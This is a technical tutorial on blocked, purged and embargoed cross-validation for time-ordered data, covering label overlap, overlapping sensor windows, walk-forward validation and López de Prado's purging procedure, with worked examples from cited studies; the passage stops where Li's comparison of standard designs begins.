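# Blocked, purged and embargoed cross-validation for data ordered in time

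## Why random splits fail on data ordered in time

Cross-validation estimates how well a predictive model will perform on data it was not trained on. The analyst trains the model on part of the data, tests it on the rest, repeats this with different parts held out, and averages the test scores. Statisticians devised the procedure for observations that are independent of one another, such as patients picked at random from a large population. But people now often apply it to data that arrives in sequence, such as share prices, hourly weather, readings from a ship's engines, or recordings of brain activity. Each observation in these series resembles the ones just before and after it, so the customary random split can give a worthless model a good score.

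That customary way is k-fold cross-validation with random assignment. The analyst gives every observation a partition label, a number from 1 to k, so that each number occurs equally often. In round 1 the observations numbered 1 form the test set and all the others the training set. In round 2 the observations numbered 2 take their turn, and after k rounds every observation has served as test data exactly once. One such round, with its own training set and test set, is a fold. If n is the number of observations and e_i is the error on observation i of the model trained without i's part of the data, the final score is

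$$\mathrm{CV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i .$$

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that for ordinary linear regression the cross-validation score estimates the average error of models fitted to other training sets from the same population, rather than the error of the final model that the analyst fits to all the data and uses. O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, similarly define the target as the expected error on a held-out observation when the model is fitted to m others, where m is the size of the training set in each round. With k = 5, m is 80% of the data, so the score usually slightly overestimates the error of a model fitted to all the data.

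Both papers assume that the observations are independent draws from one distribution. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) explains that cross-validation needs this assumption because the held-out part can stand in for new data only if it is independent of the training part and follows the same distribution. Without independence, the training set already contains information about the observation on which the error e_i is measured.

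### How neighbouring observations come to share information

Autocorrelation is the correlation of a series with itself some steps earlier or later. For a series y it is, at a distance of d steps,

$$\rho(d) = \mathrm{corr}(y_t,\, y_{t+d}).$$

Suppose the label y, the value the model has to predict, has constant mean and variance σ². Suppose also that the model predicts each test label by copying the label of the next observation in time, which a random split often places in the training set. Its mean squared error is 2σ²(1 − ρ(1)), where ρ(1) is the correlation between successive labels. If ρ(1) is 0.95, the error is a tenth of σ², so the model appears to explain 90% of the variance even though it uses no information about what drives the series.

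Such copying is legitimate if the copied value would be available in real use. A forecaster who already has yesterday's value may copy it, but nobody has tomorrow's value, and often yesterday's is missing too. Leakage is information about the test data that reaches the model in training but would be unavailable in real use. It is common. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) collected 20 papers from 17 fields that document errors in machine-learning research. All 20 reported leakage, with 329 papers affected in total. That figure covers all kinds of leakage, not only bad splits in time.

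Neighbouring observations can share information in three separate ways, and it pays to know which one is at work.

Observations close together in time may come from the same raw samples. Researchers who work with sensors usually cut a long recording into windows and compute one observation from each. If windows of 100 samples start every 50 samples, each window shares half its raw data with the next. *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection for Two-Phase Pipelines* (2026), an audit of methods for detecting pipeline leaks, treats having windows from one recording on both sides of a split as a violation of the conditions for valid cross-validation on time series.

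Their labels may cover the same future period. Suppose the label at time t is the total return of a share over the next H days. The label one day later covers H − 1 of the same days. Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, gives the resulting autocorrelation for the case where the daily returns themselves are independent:

$$\rho(d) = \frac{H-d}{H} \quad \text{for } d < H, \qquad \rho(d) = 0 \quad \text{for } d \ge H.$$

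With H = 20, adjacent labels have a correlation of 0.95 even though the returns are independent. All of that dependence comes from how the analyst defined the label.

The state of the world, or the noise in the measurements, may change slowly. At a solar power plant, the weather at noon is usually much like the weather at one o'clock. If a random split puts one of those hours in the test set and the other in the training set, the model is tested on a case very similar to one it was trained on. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) points out this risk. *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure* (Roberts, Bahn and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of predicting yearly antelope counts from rainfall. Unmeasured influences also persist from year to year, so the model's errors are similar in adjacent years. If those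 influences happen to be correlated with rainfall, the model may attribute their effect to rainfall, and a random split will not reveal the mistake.

In practice, these sources of dependence differ in how far they reach. Raw samples stop overlapping after one window length and labels after H steps, and the analyst knows both numbers in advance. Dependence from a slowly changing state has no fixed cutoff, so the analyst has to estimate its dependence scale, the number of steps after which two observations are close to independent. Many datasets combine several of these sources. For instance, windows from one recording that do not overlap still share the conditions of that day.

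### Counting the neighbours

A shuffled split assigns partition labels at random and ignores time. A contiguous split gives each partition label one unbroken stretch. Here are both for a series of 20 points and five folds:

```
time        1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9 10 11 12 13 14 15 16 17 18 19 20
shuffled    3  1  5  2  4  4  1  3  5  2  1  5  3  2  4  1  2  5  4  3
contiguous  1  1  1  1  2  2  2  2  3  3  3  3  4  4  4  4  5  5  5  5
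```

When part 3 is the test set, the shuffled split tests on points 1, 8, 13 and 20, and each has all its immediate neighbours in the training set. The contiguous split tests on points 9 to 12, of which only 9 and 12 have an immediate neighbour in the training set.

The gap between shuffled and contiguous splits widens as the series gets longer. In a shuffled 5-fold split, each neighbour of a test point has a chance of about 0.2 of landing in the same test set. Both neighbours do so with a chance of about 0.2² = 0.04, so about 96% of test points have at least one immediate neighbour in training, however long the series is. A contiguous 5-fold split has four internal boundaries, and only the test point on each side of a boundary has an immediate neighbour in training. That makes eight exposed points in total, which is 40% of a series of 20 points but 0.8% of a series of 1,000.

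Dependence can extend beyond immediate neighbours. If it reaches d steps and the blocks are at least 2d long, about 8d test points lie within range of training data, which is 80 of 1,000 for d = 10 and 800 of 1,000 for d = 100. Contiguous blocks therefore help only when they are long compared with the range of dependence. Several designs also delete training data near the test points. Purging removes observations whose label periods overlap those of the test block, an embargo removes a further stretch after the block, and h-block cross-validation removes h observations on each side of a single test point.

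Li tested shuffled and contiguous splits on data where the correct score is zero. The series consists of 3,000 independent random returns, the label is the sum of the next 20 returns, and the inputs are four moving averages of past returns. The model finds the training point with the most similar inputs and predicts that point's label. Li scored it by the correlation between predicted and actual labels, averaged over eight runs. Shuffled 5-fold cross-validation gave 0.318 and contiguous 5-fold gave 0.004, each with a standard error of 0.012.

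Moving averages change slowly, so under the random split the training point with the most similar inputs is often a neighbour in time, and its label can share up to 19 of 20 returns with the test label. Under the contiguous split, only 152 of the 3,000 test points, about 5%, are close enough to a training point for their labels to overlap. Both splits train on 80% of the data and use the same amount of data from after the test points, but the random split places that data closer to them. However, Li picked a model that mostly copies the labels of similar training points, and less flexible models have less to gain from near-copies.

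Real data support this. In *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models*, Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues (2026) predicted the fuel flow of a Canadian Coast Guard icebreaker from its speed and draft, the wind and the waves, using one reading per second. They compared a random 80:20 split with a chronological one that trains on the earliest 80% and tests on the rest. These are single splits, not k-fold, but the 96% still applies to the random one. The score is R², the share of variance the model explains; a negative value means that always predicting the average would have done better.

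| Model | Random split | Chronological split |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 0.99 | −0.36 |
| XGBoost (decision trees fitted one after another) | 0.98 | −0.10 |
| Ridge regression (a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients) | 0.80 | 0.84 |

Leakage explains only part of the fall from 0.99 to −0.36. The chronological test also requires predictions for a later period, and a random forest cannot predict values outside the range in its training data. But the later period was no harder for ridge regression, which did better than under the random split. The ranking of the models reversed, which is the second kind of damage. Roberts and colleagues warn that dependence between training and test data favours models that are too complex. Repeating the random split is no protection, because the error estimates can be stable and still wrong. Chittamuru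 and colleagues drew ten random splits, and the typical error of each model varied by less than 0.08 litres per hour between them.

### Walk-forward validation and the two targets

Contiguous labels remove most of the near-copies, yet in every round but the last the model still trains on observations from after the test block. Walk-forward validation forbids this. It tests on successive blocks and each time trains only on earlier data. For the 20-point series the two designs compare as follows:

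| Test block | Contiguous split trains on | Walk-forward trains on |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 5–20 | no test possible |
| 5–8 | 1–4 and 9–20 | 1–4 |
| 9–12 | 1–8 and 13–20 | 1–8 |
| 13–16 | 1–12 and 17–20 | 1–12 |
| 17–20 | 1–16 | 1–16 |

The method has many names. *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (2021) lists "prequential", "time series cross-validation" and "time series split", and the solar power paper calls it rolling-origin evaluation. Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, describe a version whose training set grows, as in the table, and a sliding version that drops the oldest block each time it adds a new one. The sliding version suits a process whose distant past is no longer relevant.

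Walk-forward validation trains on less data because it never uses points that come after the test data. In the table, its rounds train on 4, 8, 12 and 16 points, while every round of the contiguous split trains on 16. Li proved that a limit applies whenever training data must always precede test data: the share of the series used for training in the smallest round plus the share tested across all rounds cannot exceed 1. This is because every tested point lies at or after the first test point, and all the training data for that point's round lies before it. Walk-forward validation in the table reaches the limit exactly, with 4/20 + 16/20. The contiguous split reaches 16/20 + 20/20, which is possible only because it also trains on points that come after the test data. Small early training sets also distort comparisons between models. Complex models usually need more data to perform well, so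 averaging over the early rounds favours simple ones.

Which design is right depends on what the score is supposed to estimate. One target is performance on the future: a ship operator planning next month's voyages has no data from next month. The other is performance on unseen stretches of the same period. An analyst who wants to reconstruct three lost weeks in the middle of a sensor record has data from both sides of the hole, and a contiguous split imitates that task well. (For filling in isolated missing seconds even a shuffled split can be fair. Roberts and colleagues accept random splits where a model only has to predict within the range of times it was trained on, and call for blocks where it has to predict new periods.)

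If the series is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour does not change over time, the two targets are nearly the same, and the contiguous split has the advantage of larger training sets. Once the process drifts, the targets differ. Training on later data then addresses the question, in Li's words, "could this model family have fitted that era", which is of little use to an investor who had to act at the time, without that data. No gap around the test block fixes this, because the model has still learned from the regime in which the test takes place.

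Cerqueira and colleagues compared cross-validation with tests that keep the data in time order, using 62 real series and three artificial stationary processes. They concluded that cross-validation is usable for stationary series, but that tests in time order gave the most accurate estimates on real series with several kinds of drift. *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes a widely held view that a credible test of a forecast puts the test data after the training data.

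The choice of validation method can greatly affect how well a model predicts later data. For the icebreaker, Chittamuru and colleagues tuned XGBoost's settings once with a contiguous split and once with a variant of walk-forward validation, then tested both versions on the same later stretch of data. With speed over ground as the only speed input, R² was −0.004 after tuning with the contiguous split and 0.688 after tuning with the walk-forward variant. The comparison covers only one ship and one test period, and the difference was largest for this model and set of inputs.

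Splitting by time can also make a score too low. Seasons and weather come in stretches, so a block may contain conditions that occur nowhere else in the data. A solar model trained on spring to autumn and tested on winter has to extrapolate. Roberts and colleagues caution that the resulting error is too pessimistic if the model will never have to extrapolate in use. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* recommends holding out a full final year where possible, so that the test includes every season.

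### Two meanings of "blocked"

"Blocked cross-validation" usually means the contiguous split. Cerqueira and colleagues define it as k-fold without shuffling, where each block is the test set once and the model trains on the others. Some writers use shorter blocks. The solar power paper keeps whole days or weeks together within one fold, which creates more boundaries between training and test data. With hourly data and randomly assigned days, up to two of every 24 test hours are next to a training hour.

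Chittamuru and colleagues use "blocked" for a different design. In their "blocked time series cross-validation", they cut the series into three blocks and train a separate model on the first 90% of each block, then test it on the last 10%. Each model therefore learns from only 30% of the data, and the score measures how well a model predicts within the period of operation it was trained on.

Scores from this scheme are not comparable with those from a contiguous split. In the icebreaker study, ridge regression averaged an R² of −12.23 under it and 0.53 under contiguous 5-fold with the same inputs. Yet this scheme often gave the lowest typical errors, in litres per hour, of the three the team tried. Both can happen because R² measures errors against the variation within the test stretch, and a ship's fuel use varies little over a short stretch on a steady course. Readers who see "blocked"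 in a paper have to check whether the model trained on the other blocks or only on the earlier part of the same block.

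## Overlapping sensor windows in activity recognition

Activity recognition means working out what a person is doing from sensors on the body or around the home. A wrist sensor that takes 50 readings per second produces a stream with no natural divisions. Researchers therefore cut the stream into windows, summarise each window by a few numbers, such as the mean and standard deviation of the acceleration, and train a classifier (a model that predicts a category) to label each window as, for example, "walking" or "ironing".

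The cut depends on the window length L and the step s from the start of one window to the start of the next, both counted in readings. Two windows that lie j steps apart share L − js readings, as long as that number is positive. Direct neighbours therefore share the fraction

$$\frac{L-s}{L}.$$

Small steps are popular because they produce more windows from the same recording and more frequent predictions, but they also make neighbouring windows nearly identical. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) consider windows of L = 700 readings with a step of s = 1, where neighbours share 699 of 700 readings, or 99.86%. At 50 readings per second, each window lasts 14 seconds and the next starts a fiftieth of a second later.

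A shuffled 5-fold split puts all four nearest neighbours of a test window in the same test set with a probability of about 0.2⁴ = 0.0016. The other 99.8% of test windows each have at least one training window that shares at least 698 of their 700 readings.

### Neighbourhood bias

Researchers call the resulting inflation neighbourhood bias. Hammerla and Plötz (2015) brought it to the attention of activity recognition researchers in *Let's (not) stick together*. They showed that, because adjacent windows are not independent, random cross-validation invalidates the field's usual assumption that a model's score on people in its training data is an upper limit on its performance.

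Hammerla and Plötz's remedy was to group adjacent windows into longer "meta-segments" and assign each meta-segment to a single fold. On two datasets, they found a significant drop in performance across a variety of features and classifiers. The drop was largest for prolonged, repetitive activities, presumably because ten minutes of walking yields many similar windows even if none of them overlap. Hamidi and Osmani (2021), in *Description of Structural Biases and Associated Data in Sensor-Rich Environments*, compare a meta-segment length of 1, which is ordinary cross-validation, with a length of 20.

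The more the windows overlap, the longer a meta-segment has to be. At 50% overlap, a window shares readings only with its two direct neighbours, so in a meta-segment of 20 windows only the first and last can share readings with another fold. With L = 700 and s = 1, a meta-segment of 20 windows hardly helps, because even its middle windows share about 690 of their 700 readings with a window outside it. A meta-segment would need about 2,800 windows, nearly a minute of recording, for half of them to share no readings with windows outside it.

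Dehghani, Glatard and Shihab (2019) measured the inflation in *Subject Cross Validation in Human Activity Recognition*. Their data came from 17 people doing 33 fitness activities. They trained four simple classifiers on windows of 0.25 to 7 seconds, both without overlap and with a new window starting every 0.2 seconds. They compared ordinary 10-fold cross-validation with a version that holds out one person at a time. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of a classifier's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds.

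Ordinary cross-validation inflated the F1 scores of the two better classifiers, a decision tree and k-nearest neighbours, by about 10% when windows didn't overlap and 16% when they did. K-nearest neighbours copies the labels of the most similar training windows. The two cruder classifiers scored about the same either way.

With people held out, overlap made almost no difference to the scores, even though it produced nearly nine times as many windows, so the extra inflation came from near-copies. Because the step stayed at 0.2 seconds, longer windows overlapped more. Under ordinary cross-validation, the two better classifiers appeared to improve as windows grew, but with people held out they got worse. A researcher who tuned the window length on shuffled, overlapping windows would therefore have chosen long windows when short ones worked better on new people.

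The practice continued after these warnings. *Too Good To Be True* (Tello, Degeler and Lazovik, 2023) lists 18 papers from 2017 to 2023 that use sliding windows and a random split. In some of them, the researchers also tested on new people, saw the score fall, and attributed the drop entirely to differences in how people move.

An experiment by Tello and colleagues in a single home, called Milan, is evidence against that explanation. The home has motion and door sensors, and each window covers 30 sensor events with a step of one event. A random forest reached an F1 of 95.2% with shuffled windows and 56.6% when the team held out whole days from the same home. Some of the drop may still reflect real differences between days, which a shuffled split hides by drawing training data from all of them.

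### Magnetic fields in a mine

The 700-reading windows come from a much larger experiment, published in September 2026, in which Platte and colleagues tried to locate people underground using only the Earth's magnetic field. Ore distorts the field slightly, in ways that vary from place to place, and a phone's magnetometer can detect these distortions. In a former silver mine in Germany, two people made eleven recording walks past 49 numbered markers, with three phones side by side in a bracket. The model, an LSTM (a neural network that reads a sequence step by step), had to identify the nearest marker and, for most markers, the walking direction, which made 95 classes in all.

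The team scored it by macro precision, which is the share of the model's predictions of each class that are correct, averaged over all classes. Random guessing scores about 1/95.

They trained 1,306 models in this mine under a random split, with windows of 50 to 700 readings and steps of 1 to 100. Precision tended to rise with overlap. They then compared pairs of runs that differed only in the step. The table adds the overlap for the longest windows and an upper limit on the number of windows that the 804,543 readings can yield.

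| Step | Overlap at L = 700 | Windows, at most | Median fall in macro precision from step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.7% | 402,000 | – |
| 20 | 97.1% | 40,000 | 0.042 (43 pairs) |
| 100 | 85.7% | 8,000 | 0.256 (14 pairs) |

The figure of 0.256 reflects more than leakage, because a larger step removes the test windows' closest copies and also leaves the model with less training data. At a step of 100 there are a fiftieth as many windows as at a step of 2, about 85 per class before any are set aside for testing. A neural network with so few examples would do worse even under a fair test.

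Platte and colleagues tried to estimate this second effect from splits by phone and by person, where no test window shares readings with a training window. Doubling the step from 1 to 2 changed median precision in those splits by at most 0.011, but this is weak evidence about the effect of a fiftyfold increase. Running steps 2 and 100 under a split by person would show how much of the 0.256 comes from the smaller training set. The 0.256 could also understate the leakage, since consecutive 700-reading windows still share 86% of their data at a step of 100.

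A more direct comparison changes only the split. Across the same 112 configurations, the median precision was 0.992 under the random split, 0.797 when the test phone was absent from the training data, and 0.532 when both the person and the phone were absent.

The random split was also useless for choosing between configurations. Sixteen of them used only the total strength of the field and failed under every split. Among the other 96, the ranking under the random split had a correlation of −0.05 with the ranking on a new phone and −0.11 with the ranking on a new person. The correlation between the phone and person rankings was 0.82.

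One cause is the choice of inputs. In a second mine, the team added the phone's tilt and heading to the three components of the magnetic field. This raised median precision by 0.010 under the random split, but lowered it by 0.202 on a new phone and 0.174 on a new person. Presumably tilt and heading helped the model recognise a particular walk, which is useful only if the test windows come from the same walk. Platte and colleagues now treat a random-split score only as an upper limit and report the window overlap with it.

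### Splitting before windowing

Meta-segments and larger steps reduce the overlap between folds. Splitting the raw recording before making any windows removes it entirely. Shamim, Nuruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning*, set out the order of operations for machine sensors in July 2026:

1. Put the raw readings in time order and cut them into contiguous chunks, each several windows long.
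2. Assign whole chunks to the training, validation and test sets, and check that every class occurs in each set.
3. Make windows inside each chunk separately, so that no window crosses a boundary.
4. Compute any rescaling of the inputs from the training windows alone, and apply it unchanged to the others. If rare classes need extra artificial examples, add them only to the training set.
5. Check that no raw reading occurs in more than one set.

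Cutting a recording into chunks before extracting windows loses some windows, because none may cross the ends of a chunk. With a step of 1, a chunk three windows long yields almost a third fewer windows than the same stretch of an uncut recording. This order also leaves no gap between chunks, so the last reading of a training chunk can come directly before the first reading of a test chunk. The two chunks share no data, but they may still be alike.

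Shamim and colleagues tested several orders on vibration data from a bearing that ran until it failed. A network classified the stage of wear from windows of 30 rows, each summarising 50 vibration readings. They used the same raw data and network for every order.

| Order of operations | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Shuffle single rows into sets, then make windows | 21.7% (one run) |
| Make windows with a step of 1, then shuffle them into sets | 99.90% ± 0.20 |
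| Assign 16 contiguous chunks, then make windows | 13.03% ± 26.06 |
| Assign 44 contiguous chunks, then make windows | 30.00% ± 15.49 |

The ± figures are standard deviations over five training runs. Splitting the data before making the windows is not enough. The first design did this too, but it scattered single rows, so each "window" combined 30 unrelated moments. With only 16 chunks, some classes were missing from the validation or test set. Only the design with 44 chunks has no readings shared between sets and every class in each set, and there the network did no better than guessing.

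The labels help to explain the 99.90%. Nobody had measured the wear, so the team defined each stage by its position in the record. A near-copy of a test window in the training data comes from almost the same point in the record, so it usually has the same label, and a network can classify the test window by matching the two.

However, the fall to 30% reflects an ordinary training failure as well as leakage. The team used the network's error on a second task, predicting remaining lifetime, to decide when to stop training, and the network's classification accuracy on unseen bearing data collapsed within the first five passes through the training set. In the finished version, with three classes, accuracy was 26.9%, whereas always naming the first stage would have given about 55%. The same chunk-first procedure gave 84% on a larger set of simulated jet engines, so it does not by itself make a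 model fail.

### One row per second aboard a ship

Neighbourhood bias can occur without overlapping windows. In the icebreaker data of Chittamuru and colleagues, each observation is a single second, and no two observations share a sensor reading. Even so, the random forest scored almost perfectly under a random split and much worse under a chronological one.

The team's data preparation made neighbouring rows even more alike. To isolate steady cruising, they kept only stretches of more than 20 minutes in which fuel flow, speed, rudder angle and heading stayed close to their five-minute averages, and trimmed the ends. That reduced 26 million rows to 3.88 million. The team also interpolated hourly wave data from a weather archive to match the ship's readings. Thousands of consecutive rows therefore have almost the same waves, draft and speed, and a flexible model can use that combination to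 identify the hour and reproduce its fuel flow from the training data.

Such memorization helps little in a new period. When the models used both speed over ground and speed through water, observed fuel flow on the later data ran from about 230 to 1,150 litres per hour, but most of the random forest's predictions lay between 450 and 850. Ridge regression's predictions followed the whole range. Even a formula with three fitted numbers, based on the cube of the speed and on the draft, had a typical error of 86 litres per hour, lower than that of every tuned tree model that used the same speed measure.

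The high sampling rate makes this so severe. Many older fuel models used the crew's daily reports, which are far enough apart that a random split does much less harm. Researchers then kept using random splits on data from fast sensors. Chittamuru and colleagues cite an oil tanker study that reached an R² of 0.9977 with random splits of one-second data covering less than five days. In their own comparison of models, they averaged the errors within each of 100 stretches of the test period, because treating each second as independent would have made the differences between models look far too certain.

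### Holding out time and holding out people

Splitting the data by time tests whether a model trained on a person's data recognises that person's activities at another time. This suits a watch that its owner calibrates before use. Holding out people tests whether the model works for someone who is not in the training data, as it must in a product used without calibration. In the usual method, leave-one-subject-out cross-validation, researchers train the model on everyone except one person, test it on that person, and repeat this for each person. With many people, they hold out groups instead.

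Holding out people also stops overlap between training and test windows, since no window contains readings from two people. But a lower score could then mean that the training set no longer contains near-copies of the test windows, that the model does worse on new people, or both. Separating these effects requires a third split, which holds out a period of time from each person's recording.

Quiroz, Geangu and Yong (2018) ran all three in *Emotion-Recognition Using Smart Watch Sensor Data*. Participants wore a smartwatch while walking along a corridor, either after watching happy or sad film clips or while listening to music. The model used one-second windows with 50% overlap to predict which mood the clip or music was meant to induce. The table gives their logistic regression result for the film group, alongside results from the other studies. The measures differ between rows, so only results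 within a row can be compared.

| Data | Measure | Shuffled windows | Time held out | People held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood from a smartwatch, Quiroz and colleagues | accuracy | 0.818 | 0.682 | 0.515 |
| Milan home, Tello and colleagues | F1 | 0.952 | 0.566 | – |
| PAMAP2 (9 people, body sensors), Tello and colleagues | F1 | 0.920 | – | 0.857 |
| MHEALTH (10 people, body sensors), Tello and colleagues | F1 | 0.980 | – | 0.858 |
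| Silver mine, Platte and colleagues | macro precision | 0.992 | – | 0.532 |

For the smartwatch, the model did no better on new people than always guessing the more common mood, which scores 0.508. A test with shuffled windows would not have revealed this. The middle score of 0.682 suggests that the model did learn something about each wearer, but perhaps not their mood. Each mood was recorded on a separate walk, and the rest of that walk was still in the training set, so the model may have recognised the walk instead. The two drops in score also can't be cleanly attributed to separate causes, because the first two scores come from models trained on one person and the third from a model trained on all the others.

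The right test depends on its purpose. Dehghani and colleagues point out that holding out people underestimates the performance of a system that will keep learning from its user. With few participants, the result also depends heavily on who they are. The PAMAP2 and MHEALTH scores, for example, each come from two test participants.

The same choice arises with data from machines. Shamim and colleagues used data from 100 jet engines, with an average of 206 rows each, and cut it into chunks of about 150 rows. Many engines must therefore extend over two or more chunks, which can end up in both the training and test sets. The 84% largely measures performance on unseen stretches of engines that are already in the training set. An airline that wants to know how well the model would work on a new engine would need a split by engine.

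Test data held out by one variable can still overlap with the training data in another. In the silver mine, the three phones in the bracket recorded the same walks at the same moments. Platte and colleagues hold out only the phone in their phone test, so the training set may contain the same seconds of the same walk, recorded by the phone next to it. A stricter test would hold out the walk as well as the phone.

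## Stock-return labels that look ahead: purging, embargo and combinatorial splits

Sensor windows overlap because their inputs come from the same readings. In models that predict share prices, the overlap is in the labels. An investor who plans to hold a share for a week wants to know its return over the coming week, so the analyst labels each day with the return over the days that follow it. How far into the future these data reach is the label horizon. With a horizon of H trading days and daily returns r, the label for day t is

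$$Y_t = r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + \dots + r_{t+H}.$$

(Adding daily returns is exact if the analyst measures them as changes in the logarithm of the price, and a good approximation otherwise.)

The label for day t + d sums the returns from day t + d + 1 to day t + d + H, so for d below H it shares H − d returns with the label for day t. If the daily returns are independent, each with variance σ², only the shared returns contribute to the covariance, which is (H − d)σ². Each label has variance Hσ², so the correlation is (H − d)/H, as already quoted. For five-day labels this is 0.8 between neighbouring days, then 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and it reaches zero at a distance of five days.

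An analyst could avoid the overlap by keeping only every fifth day, but that would cut 1,000 observations to 200, and most analysts keep all the days. In a shuffled 5-fold split, practically every test label then overlaps with at least one training label, because each label overlaps with eight others, four on each side.

López de Prado (2017), in *The 10 Reasons Most Machine Learning Funds Fail*, compares overlapping return labels to a laboratory where someone spills blood from each patient's tube into the next nine. A researcher looking for the causes of high cholesterol then can't tell whose cholesterol a tube contains. When labels overlap, a classifier can do well even with an irrelevant input, if the input changes slowly enough for the model to match neighbouring days.

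### Purging

López de Prado's remedy is to delete every training observation whose label period overlaps the label period of a test observation. Let a_i and b_i be the first and last day whose returns enter the label of observation i. The procedure, including an optional embargo of h days, is then:

1. Record a_i and b_i for every observation.
2. Choose a test block. All other observations are candidates for training.
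3. Delete candidate i if, for any test observation j, a_i ≤ b_j + h and b_i ≥ a_j. With h = 0 this is purging alone.
4. Train on the remaining candidates, predict the test block, and move on to the next block.

López de Prado writes the overlap condition as three cases: the training label starts inside the test label's period, ends inside it, or spans all of it. The two inequalities in step 3 cover all three.

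In an example with 1,000 days of data, the test block runs from day 401 to day 500, and each day's label is the sum of the next five daily returns. The test labels therefore cover the returns from day 402 to day 505. Purging removes any training day whose label includes one of those returns. The table also shows a 10-day embargo.

| Days | Returns in their labels | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 1–396 | 2–401 | training |
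| 397–400 | 398–405 | purged |
| 401–500 | 402–505 | test |
| 501–504 | 502–509 | purged |
| 505–514 | 506–519 | embargo |
| 515–1,000 | 516–1,005 | training |

Purging costs eight days and the embargo ten more, so 882 of the 900 candidates remain. (The prices have to run to day 1,005 for the last label to exist.)

Some implementations delete one more day on each side. If the analyst records a label's period by its prices, the label of day 396 runs from the closing price of day 396 to that of day 401, where the first test label starts. López de Prado's intervals include their endpoints, so day 396 counts as overlapping, as does day 505. The labels of these two days each share a price with a test label but no return, so if returns are independent, deleting them does not affect leakage.

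A real investor also could not have used the days deleted before the block. On the evening of day 401, the label of day 397 still lacks the return of day 402. The latest complete label is that of day 396, where the training data in the table stop. Li makes the same point about walk-forward validation, which trains only on earlier days but still needs a gap to avoid training on outcomes that were not yet known.

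With a fixed horizon, the analyst can delete H − 1 observations on each side, but the general rule is useful when the horizon varies. López de Prado recommends labels that follow a trade until the price reaches a profit or loss limit, or a maximum holding time runs out. Such a trade may end after two days in a turbulent week but last the full period in a calm month. Observations from neighbouring days can therefore have label periods of very different lengths, and a training label can span a test label completely. Software that deletes a fixed number of observations has to assume the longest possible horizon to be safe, so it deletes some observations needlessly.

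Purging also leaves overlap among the training labels. Each daily return in the example enters five labels, so 900 training labels contain far less information than 900 independent ones would. López de Prado handles this when fitting the model. He divides each daily return by the number of labels that include it, then weights each label by the size of the divided returns it covers. For models that train on random samples of the data, he draws observations one at a time and lowers the chance of picking one that overlaps with those already drawn.

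### Why the embargo comes only after the test block

After purging, training and test labels share no returns, but the returns behind them may still be related. Large price movements tend to cluster, so a label that depends on volatility is informative about labels weeks away. The inputs also carry information from the test period into the training set. If one input is the average return over the past 20 days, its value on day 505 uses the returns of days 486 to 505, all of which also enter test labels. A training observation from day 505 therefore pairs a summary of test outcomes with the outcome that followed them.

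An embargo removes the training observations directly after the test block, where such dependence is strongest. López de Prado applies no embargo before the block because the labels that remain there after purging contain only information that was available when the test began. An investor on day 401 knows the label of day 396 but nothing about day 505. If the label of day 396 helps to predict the next one, the investor may use it, and deleting it would make the test harder than real trading.

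This argument assumes that the investor retrains the model just before the test block begins. A fund that retrains once a year will often use a model whose training data ended months earlier. Its test should have a gap before the block as well, to reflect the model's age rather than to prevent leakage.

The embargo is counted from the end of the last test label, not from the last test day. López de Prado implements it by adding h days to the end of each test label and then purging as before. In the example, the last test label ends on day 505, and the embargo extends it to day 515. Purging then removes every training label that begins by day 515, so training resumes with day 515, whose label begins on day 516. An analyst who counted ten days from day 500, the last test day, would delete days 501 to 510. Purging already removes four of those days, so the embargo would last only six.

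Software packages describe the embargo differently. The trading library mizarlabs defines it as the minimum time between the end of a test label and a training prediction, which agrees with López de Prado. In skfolio, a Python library for building portfolios, the documentation of the *CombinatorialPurgedCV* class defines the purge and the embargo as numbers of observations. The purge applies on both sides of a test set and the embargo only after it. Both are zero by default, so a user who does not set them gets no purging or embargo.

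López de Prado suggests an embargo of about 1% of the number of observations and writes that this is often enough to prevent all leakage. The rule gives the ten days in the example, but it makes the embargo's width depend on the length of the record rather than on how long the dependence in the data lasts.

### A test on pure noise

Li's September 2026 experiment on 3,000 random returns, with H = 20, isolates the leakage from overlapping labels. Because the returns are random, any score above zero is either leakage or chance. The model copies the label of the training day whose four moving averages are most similar. These averages give recent days more weight, and a day's weight halves every 5, 10, 20 or 40 days, depending on the average.

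Li first tested one day at a time and deleted the g days on each side of it from the training set, which is h-block cross-validation with h = g. The last column gives the correlation between the test label and the closest label still in the training set, calculated as (H − d)/H with d = g + 1.

| Days deleted on each side (g) | Reported correlation (true value 0) | Correlation with the closest remaining label |
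|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.340 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.134 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.071 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.040 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.023 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.012 | 0.45 |
| 12 | 0.004 | 0.35 |
| 14 | 0.000 | 0.25 |
| 16 or more | about 0 | 0.15 or less |

The false skill falls much faster than the overlap. Deleting two days on each side removes more than half of the false skill, although the nearest remaining labels still share 17 of their 20 returns with the test label. This happens because the model copies a neighbour's label only if it picks that neighbour as the best match. With nothing deleted, the score is 0.340. A copied label correlates with the true one at no more than 0.95, so the best match was a nearby day in somewhat more than a third of cases. As the gap widens, the inputs of the nearest remaining days become less like those of the test day, and the best match is more often an unrelated day from another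 part of the series.

The distance at which the false skill vanishes in the table is specific to this model and these inputs. At g = 12 the label correlation is still 0.35, and another model could exploit that overlap better. Inputs that change more slowly, such as a one-year average, would also keep nearby days similar for longer. Purging the full label horizon removes the false skill for any model, as long as label overlap is the only source of dependence.

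Li then ran the standard designs on the same data:

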